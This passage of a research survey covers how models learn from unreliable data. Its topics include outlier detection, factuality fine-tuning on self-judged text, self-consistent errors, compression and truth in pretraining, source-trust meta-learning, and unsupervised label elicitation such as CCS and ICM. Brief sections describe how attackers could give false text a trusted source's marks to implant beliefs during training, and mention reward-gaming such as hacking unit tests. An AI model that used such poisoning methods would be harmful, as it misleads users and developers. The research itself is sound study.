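The most direct reply to Li and colleagues is to include some unfamiliar data in training. Outlier exposure adds examples from outside the known classes and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. The noise training by Hein and colleagues is a version of this. When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, with photographs from other classes as the added examples, detection improved for most kinds of unfamiliar photograph but not for handwritten digits. Teaching the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images also made it more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones, such as noisy images.

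The method also requires guessing which outliers will turn up. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a detector for text, uses a large and varied collection of web pages as a stand-in for future outliers, because examples that fully represent them are hard to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled outliers tend to do best, but that they need complete and accurately labelled data. A learner with corrupted data does not have this.

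Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of that extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Distances between features don't need outliers, but they do need a decision about which features matter. The common Mahalanobis distance from a class average μ is

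d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the input's features and Σ describes how the features normally vary. If the features vary independently, a difference of 3 adds 9 to d² when a feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when it is 3. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 points by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. They had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose them, however, and a choice that was best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

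Ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several models. If one model assigns a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and another assigns the reverse, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33. The difference of about 0.37 measures disagreement, and it would be zero if both models assigned "dog" a probability of 0.9. The hope is that models agree on inputs similar to their training data and disagree on others.

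Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the models in an ensemble converge on the same answers, so their disagreement vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, they approximated the full range of models that fit the data and found that detection got worse as the training set grew. Real training sets are finite, so ensembles can still help before this happens. Instead of using several models, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran one network 50 times with random parts switched off. This improved the best result on all nine test sets for a classifier with 200 classes, but on only one of nine for a classifier with ten.

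### Language models that judge their own training data

Fine-tuning a language model on true statements that it doesn't already know can make it less accurate, perhaps because this teaches it to make specific claims about subjects it knows little about. Researchers have therefore suggested that a model might do better to train on statements it already believes, even if some of them are false.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with three older models of about seven billion parameters each. The models had to write biographies, plot summaries or explanations of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten answers to each prompt. The researchers split each text into short claims, filtered the claims, and had another model join the remaining ones into a paragraph.

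One filter kept only claims that an automatic checker found to be supported by Wikipedia. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a claim is true. To stop one method from winning merely by producing shorter texts, the researchers kept the same number of claims in every condition. They then tested each fine-tuned model on new subjects. These are the results for Mistral-7B on biographies:

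| Training text | Filter | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Answers declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1% |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% | 10.1 | 27% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32% |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 29% |
| Model's own | Checker | 69.5% | 11.2 | 28% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29% |

The model's own text, filtered with the probe, beat unfiltered Wikipedia text by 12 to 37 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and subject, even though only 64–86% of the claims in the filtered text were supported. Most of the gain came from using the model's own text and filtering it at all. Replacing the checker with the probe added 0.1 to 8 points.

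The probe also relies more on outside information than the phrase "the model's own judgement" suggests. The researchers trained it on claims about 151 to 250 other subjects, which the checker had labelled using Wikipedia. The same checker, which agreed with human labels on about 83% of claims in a separate test, also graded the final answers. If the checker has a systematic bias, the probe could have learned to predict what the checker marks as correct rather than what is true.

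Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, built a similar filter, NOVA, for data that pairs instructions with target responses. The model first answers each instruction several times. NOVA represents each answer as a point, using the model's activations, and measures the spread of the points by

½ ln det Σ + constant,

where Σ is their covariance. Answers with similar meanings lie close together and give a low value. NOVA then groups the answers by meaning and finds the group that matches the target response. If seven out of ten answers are in that group, the target's score is 0.7. The familiarity score is this fraction divided by the spread.

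NOVA ranks training examples by familiarity and by a quality model trained on expert preferences, then keeps those with the best average rank. Using 5% of a dataset written by GPT-4, it raised the factual accuracy of biographies written by Llama-3-8B from 41.9% to 50.5%. Three filters that select for quality reached about 47% with the same amount of data, so more than half of the improvement may have come from training on a small, well-chosen set. Without the quality model, accuracy rose to 55.6%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.6 to 48.6.

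### What a familiarity filter throws away

The matching score at the heart of NOVA measures what the model already believes. Here is how it would treat four kinds of target response if the model answered ten times:

| Target response | Answers that match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the model knows it | 9 | 0.9 |
| True, but new to the model | 0 | 0 |
| False, and the model believes it | 9 | 0.9 |
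| False, and the model doesn't believe it | 0 | 0 |

Such a filter removes new truths along with implausible falsehoods. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the probe for Llama-2 rejected every claim taken from the Wikipedia biographies, leaving nothing to train on. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be vaguer than those that only the checker accepted. For George Washington, only the probe accepted the claim that his mother remarried, while only the checker accepted the claim about his birthplace.

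The fine-tuned models inherited this vagueness. Mistral's biographies also became much shorter, and two annotators who read 100 of them agreed that only 37 were solid and detailed. If a model knows nothing about a field, this kind of training can at best teach it to say so. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also warns that a model may learn to decline more often when asked about people from groups that its training data covered poorly.

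On short trivia questions, the probe did slightly worse than the checker. Mistral's accuracy was 68.3% before fine-tuning, 71.0% with the probe and 72.9% with the checker. Training on the correct answers lowered it to 44.2%. So the case for self-judged data is strongest when training is meant to change how a model uses what it already knows. Filtering out everything unfamiliar would keep a model from learning about this year's discoveries.

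### Errors that a model repeats

The false belief in the third row is harder to deal with, because asking the model again seems to confirm it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models in this range improve, a growing share of their remaining errors will therefore pass a consistency check.

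Tan and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's stated belief that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
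| Same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement between samples fails to detect these errors almost by definition, since every sample gives the same wrong answer. The lower results for probes are more informative, because they suggest that the model's activations also separate knowledge from consistent errors less clearly than from guesses.

A second model helps because it often has different false beliefs. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 87% agreement among wrong answers about Colombian law, which covers only questions that both models got wrong and that had few wrong options. The 9.6% is lower partly because it also counts questions that the larger model may have answered correctly, and there may be many of these.

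The size of the second model also matters. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. Tan and colleagues trained all these probes on answers they had marked as right or wrong.

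## What ordinary training does with contradictory data

A learner would have less need for added filters and detectors if ordinary training already favoured the truth. A language model's training text contains both sides of many disagreements, usually without labels showing which side is right. The model could still come to favour true statements if they are easier to predict than false ones.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) looked for such a tendency during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. The researchers gave models examples of claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that tracks what sounds true does badly on this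 test. Scores moved back and forth during pretraining instead of rising steadily. This result is hard to interpret, because a model could fail on a misconception just by having seen it more often than the truth in its training text. Smaller experiments can control how often the misconception and the truth appear.

### The compression argument

Data compression gives one reason to expect a preference for truth. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store.

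Suppose a collection contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each with a wrong answer drawn at random from 16 possibilities. Storing the wrong answers takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total, because none of them helps to predict another. The right answers all follow from the rules of multiplication, which the model has to learn only once. If every wrong answer is instead the right answer plus 1, one short rule produces all 1,000 of them, so they take almost no space to store. If training favours whatever compresses well, it should resist independent errors but only weakly resist errors that follow a common rule.

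Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, breaks the total cost of storing such data into four parts:

length = true rules + false rules + which system produced each answer + each answer, given its system.

The last part takes many bits if the errors are random, but almost none if they follow a single false rule. If ten false rules take turns at random, it grows by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for each wrong answer. By this argument, truth should do better as the number of competing false rules increases.

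Krestnikov presents this as a description of an idealised learner, but it does not by itself imply a preference for truth. As with noisy image labels, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If half the answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over 16 wrong ones, the best prediction assigns a probability of 1/2 to the right answer and 1/32 to each wrong one. The right answer is then 16 times as probable as any particular wrong answer, but only as probable as all of them combined. Raising its probability to 59% on every problem would increase the expected loss slightly, by about 0.016. Any real preference for the right answer would have to come from ways a trained network differs from this ideal predictor.

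### Measuring the preference

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the right answer is 2x + 15. With random errors, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2x + 11. With consistent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

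The main measure is the share of probability that the model gives to the right solution:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + total P of all the wrong solutions the error generator can produce].

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take, so 50% is the null value, the score to expect if the model has no preference.

A simpler measure, pair accuracy, compares the right solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the right one is more probable. This exaggerates the preference for right solutions when errors vary. In the example with 16 wrong answers, the ideal predictor would give the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/32. Its pair accuracy would be 100%, even though it is no more likely to be right than wrong.

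The next table shows the results for random errors. In the second collection, each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, but not both.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, main collection | Share, main collection | Share, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

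At 86 million parameters, both collections show a preference of about nine points for the right solution. Pair accuracy overstates this preference about fourfold. Using only the wrong solution that appeared in training, instead of the full set of wrong solutions, gives a share of 77.6%, which overstates it about threefold.

The shares below 50% don't show that small models prefer falsehoods, because a model that can't do the mathematics also scores low. In a related experiment without any wrong solutions, the smallest model gave the right solution a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. Small models could therefore weakly prefer truth, but their poor mathematics could hide this.

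The preference persisted when Krestnikov added more random errors. With four wrong solutions for every right one, a model that matched frequencies would assign the right one 20% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model assigned it 36%, so the wrong solutions together were still more probable.

The models also generated their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was at least ten percentage points at every model size. Part of it may arise without any preference for truth, because random errors spread probability across many wrong solutions, so the right one can rank first without becoming more probable.

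### One consistent false rule

The preference disappeared when the errors were consistent. In the main collection, models of the four sizes favored the right solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of problems. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. When the two solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. In the second collection, it was 50.1% at 86 million parameters.

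The model then favours whichever rule appears more often. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 40% of the training solutions were right, and in 90% when 20% were right. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

Krestnikov found much the same in Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing each name, place or other detail with the same substitute every time. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. With random replacements, they favoured it in about 70%. This figure means little, because so many false paragraphs were possible that a model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would favour the original in nearly 100% of pairs.

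Consistency is evidently not always enough for a model to adopt an error. In a separate set of problems, the false rule was consistent and used a single stored constant, but the share of the right answer was 62.6% for the smallest model and 55.6% for the largest. Krestnikov could not say which property of this rule made it behave differently from the other consistent rules.

Checks between problems may also help. When Krestnikov added steps that tested the false rules' results against other kinds of problem, the smallest model favoured the right solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. At 86 million parameters, the share rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. These are only pair accuracies, so the true preference could be smaller.

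### Predictability matters more than simplicity

The first version of the paper claimed that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim in the current version, from November 2026, after measuring shares as well as pairs. One of the experiments behind it assigned each problem at random to one of several false rules. The smallest model gave these results:

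| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Share of the right solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Extra rules made each particular false solution harder to predict, so the right one won more of the comparisons. But the false solutions as a group gained probability, contrary to the compression argument's prediction. Another experiment increased the number of constants in the false rule from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, this raised the right answer's share against the single false answer used in training from 55.6% to 71.8%, but lowered its share against all possible false answers from 55.6% to 51.3%.

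Krestnikov also withdrew two claims. One was that models actively prefer consistent errors to the truth, a result that came from the difference in length. The other was that the preference over random errors exists at every model size, which depended on pair accuracy.

A further experiment varied how easily the model could learn to predict the false answers. Each false answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus one of ten fixed offsets. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers determined the offset. If a last digit of 3 meant adding 4, for example, the false answer to 23 × 14 would be 326 instead of 322. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest version, a formula using all the numbers in the problem selected the false answer from a larger set, and no model learned to predict it.

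Krestnikov tested these models, which had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, on problems that were not in their training data. The table shows the share that went to the right answer, which would be about 50% if the models had no preference.

| What determines the false answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
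| Formula that no model learned | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – | – | – |
| Two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – | – | – |
| One digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The formula that no model learned is short and deterministic, but its errors had the same effect as random ones. The effect of an error seems to depend on whether the learner can predict it, and a learner can't always predict errors that have a simple description. A more capable model could therefore learn a pattern in errors that another model treats as noise.

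The models could give the right answer a share of only 43% to 45% and still prefer it to the false one. When Krestnikov compared the right answer with only the false answer that the digit selected, the right one had about 64% of the probability at 474 million parameters. If we treat these averages as a single typical problem, the right answer has 43%, the selected false answer 24% and the remaining false answers 32%. A model that had fully learned both rules and had no preference would give the right answer and the selected false answer 50% each. The low share could reflect a move towards the false rule or just less certainty about the multiplication. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the random and one-digit collections contained different problems.

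It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. Krestnikov trained the three models above one billion parameters on less than half of their training collection, and trained at most two of each kind. Network design may matter too. The models in the last table use a newer design than the smaller ones, and an older-style model with 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% against random errors. Krestnikov makes no claims about the far larger models that companies sell.

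### Learning which sources to trust

Real documents often contain clues about where they came from, and these clues could help with consistent falsehoods. If encyclopedia articles help a model predict other text and anonymous forum posts don't, training might teach the model to absorb more from encyclopedias. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found an effect like this in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* and later named it implicit meta-learning (meta-learning means learning how to learn).

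They started with 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, such as when the person was born. They replaced most of the names with random strings, called aliases, and wrote definitions that linked aliases to people. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The two tags were also random strings, so the model had no earlier reason to trust either.

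In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of people's aliases and on answered questions about them, as separate examples. Definitions with one tag, the trusted one, always agreed with the answers, while those with the other tag always named the wrong person. In the second stage, they trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, some with the trusted tag and some with the other, and included no questions about these aliases.

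| Group | People | Definition | Questions in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, trusted tag | 25% | Correct | Yes |
| First stage, untrusted tag | 25% | Wrong | Yes |
| First stage, alias only | 10% | None | Yes |
| First stage, real name kept | 10% | None | Yes |
| Second stage, trusted tag | 10% | Correct | No |
| Second stage, untrusted tag | 10% | Correct | No |
| Never seen in training | 10% | None | No |

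After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the trusted tag. The result held over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups. Both sets of definitions were correct, and neither helped to predict anything else in the second stage, so the difference must have come from what the model learned about the tags in the first stage. Accuracy on the never-seen group is the baseline for guessing, and it is well above zero because some questions, such as those about gender, have few possible answers.

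Within each stage, the training loss was almost the same for definitions with either tag, even though the model absorbed one kind more than the other. A low loss on a statement means that the model can predict its words, but the model may still not use the statement to answer questions.

The model also did not completely ignore the wrong definitions, even though five training questions about each alias contradicted them. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with wrong definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the false information.

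Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in several other settings, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an image classifier and a small language model trained from scratch, where it was weak. It also appeared when they combined the two stages. It disappeared on questions that asked who an alias stood for when the definition gave the name before the alias. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

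Nobody has a full explanation. The model may have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't", but Krasheninnikov points out in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that this doesn't explain why the model would learn differently from new definitions. The model may instead store all the definitions and retrieve only those with the trusted tag. A probe on the model's activations failed to detect which tag an alias had, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

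Krasheninnikov and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on how training examples change the model's weights. After the first stage, learning a new definition with the trusted tag changed the weights in a way more similar to how learning the answers about that person changed them. Training on larger batches, which should weaken this alignment, did weaken the effect, but it also made the model worse at everything else. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the behaviour more abstractly, as inferring from the training data how reliable each source is.

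*Taken out of context* (2023) measured how strong such trust can become. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on two invented news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one of the sources. They then asked the model about the other 20.

| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Model's answers that matched TechNews |
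|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it in nearly every disagreement. If TechNews were wrong as often about the remaining chatbots, about 23% of the model's answers would repeat TechNews's mistakes. The test also only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive.

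### Source labels in real training data

Real training data rarely has such clear labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, notes that developers usually pretrain language models on documents that don't identify their source. A model then has to tell sources apart mainly by their style, which is easy to imitate.

Developers could add each document's source back to the training data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) placed each document's web address in front of its text, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported a similar speed-up from quality scores, but only when the scores were fine-grained.

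Faster learning doesn't show that these models learned which sources to trust. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a version with each address replaced by a random string, which removes the address's meaning but still shows which documents share a source. From this and other variations, it concluded that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source or topic. The groups might help the model give more weight to useful sources, or they might just help it organise what it learns, whatever the sources' quality. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also make models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage.

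### When a trusted source is wrong

A model is more likely to absorb a false statement if it carries a tag that usually marks true ones. In another experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 5% of the definitions with the trusted tag were wrong and 5% of those with the untrusted tag were correct. They then asked the model who aliases stood for. It had absorbed the false definitions with the trusted tag more than the true ones with the untrusted tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model ignored the tags and relied on the questions.

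Training would instill a falsehood about a new subject even more easily. Every definition in the second stage of the original experiment was correct, but the aliases were random strings that appeared nowhere else. If "xyz" had really stood for Socrates, a trusted definition linking it to Cleopatra would have changed the model in the same way.

Attackers could exploit this by placing false text where it carries the mark of a trusted source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of eight news outlets, found that models that process both images and text treat some news brands as more credible than others. It warns that someone could use a brand's identity to make false content more believable or to suppress true content. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a related concern about popular conspiracy theories and misunderstandings. Even without an attacker, many documents that support one another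 could make a false source look reliable.

A model can recognise a document as suspicious and still learn its content. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated artificially written documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as much as documents that carried an explicit warning. Training on them still changed the model's beliefs.

Repetition can also override a language model's preference for credible sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting information from invented sources into the prompts of 13 open language models. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information reversed this preference. The repetition added no independent evidence, so it should not have changed the models' answers.

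## Choosing labels that fit together

A model trained on unreliable statements learns some of their errors, whether it weighs the statements by source or by frequency. Some researchers have therefore tried setting the supplied labels aside and giving a pretrained language model only the questions. They then look for the set of answers that fits together best, as scored by the model. This can work only if the model has already learned most of the answers and the true answers fit together better than the alternatives.

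### Two earlier uses of coherence

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's internal activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" statement and the average "No" activations from each "No" statement, so that the last word no longer separates them. Finally, it trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true by minimising

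loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. With p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. But the CCS loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so they used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test labels.

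In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the problem goes well beyond this swap. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompts included the opinion of an expert called Alice, CCS mostly learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. The methods seemed to find whichever feature the model represented most strongly.

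Another early approach keeps the outside labels but lets a model disagree with them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers fine-tuned large models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones. Given enough data, a large model would learn to copy the small model's errors, so they added a confidence term to the loss. As EleutherAI, a research group, writes it out, the term changes the training target to

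(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the weak model gives a claim a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α = 0.5. The target is then 0.65 instead of 0.3, so the student still rates the claim as more likely true than false.

The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak model) / (student trained on correct labels − weak model).

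With the smallest weak model and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, the term did slightly worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI later found only weak evidence of a benefit with an 8-billion-parameter student, which did better with the term on 16 of 21 datasets. EleutherAI also tried dropping the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with a probe on the student's activations, but this did worse than ordinary training. A newer method, *Trust Functions* (2026), instead estimates the probability that each weak label is correct.

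### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, discard outside labels entirely. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. They call the first property mutual predictability. For a labelled dataset D, it is

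P(D) = Σ ln P(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples).

To compute each term, ICM puts the other examples and their labels in the model's prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. P(D) is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can infer from the examples.

Giving every example the same label also makes a predictable pattern. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), a count of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "true". The full score is

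U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means getting a program past its automatic checks without making it work. Claims 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is set to 1. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

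| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The third labelling is free of contradictions but mixes two standards, so its labels don't help predict one another. The second applies the wrong standard consistently, as if "harmless" meant "harmful". Logic can't distinguish it from the first labelling. Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless", learned from human text, makes the first more probable. ICM can therefore choose between a labelling and its exact opposite, which CCS can't, but it does so using information from pretraining.

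Which labelling scores higher also depends on the weight α. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, at which the first labelling would score −21.1 and the contradictory all-true labelling would score higher, at −14.3. They found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### The search

With 1,000 yes-or-no examples there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to check. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then repeats these steps:

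1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labelled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try all the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T).

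The temperature T falls from 10 as the search goes on, so ICM becomes less likely to accept changes that lower the score. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step but only about 21% at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a labelling that no single change can improve.

The repair step lets the search undo its early mistakes. If claim 1 starts as "true" and the model then labels claim 2 "true" too, ICM compares "true, false" with "false, true" and can correct claim 1's label. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

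### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels for three standard tasks: judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). A fourth task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
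|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The supplied labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each is one annotator's judgement. The Alpaca test labels come from a majority vote of four people, so ICM's advantage there is over noisy human labels.

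Wen and colleagues included the gender task because language models are much better at it than people. Five annotators scored an estimated 60%, compared with about 80% for ICM. A method that ignores human labels has an obvious advantage when those labels are this poor.

They also checked whether the models were insensitive to label errors by comparing ICM's labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Prompts containing ICM's labels gave better results. This is the opposite of the usual result, in which random errors do less damage than patterned ones. This is probably because ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would have made anyway, so they teach it little new, whereas random errors obscure the task. If so, training on ICM's labels also gives the model little chance to correct its own misconceptions.

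ICM failed when Wen and colleagues tested it on a preference that the model had no way of knowing. They invented a person who likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labelling the poems by this rule would have been consistent, and a model shown enough examples could probably have learned to predict the labels. But many other rules are just as coherent, and nothing in the unlabelled poems favours this one.

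### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Production examples are too long to fit hundreds in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part. Where labels conflicted, they kept the one with the highest confidence and changed the others to match.

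They used this version to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained a reward model on these labels to score responses, and used its scores to train an assistant through reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with high-quality human labels. The two assistants performed about equally on average, though the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

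The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus was the judge in this comparison, so the result depends on how good that judge is. In a direct test of the two reward models, however, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average with 5,000 examples. It reached 66% on two difficult parts of the test where most reward models did little better than chance. The human labels evidently contained information that ICM could not extract from the model.

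People still chose the standard, "helpful, harmless, and honest." Wen and colleagues say people would also need to check whether a model interprets such a standard as intended.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence?

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) investigates which parts of ICM matter. The simplest method it tests put a few examples in the prompt with random labels, half "true" and half "false". This closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Even wrongly labelled examples show a model what the task is and what form the answer should take.

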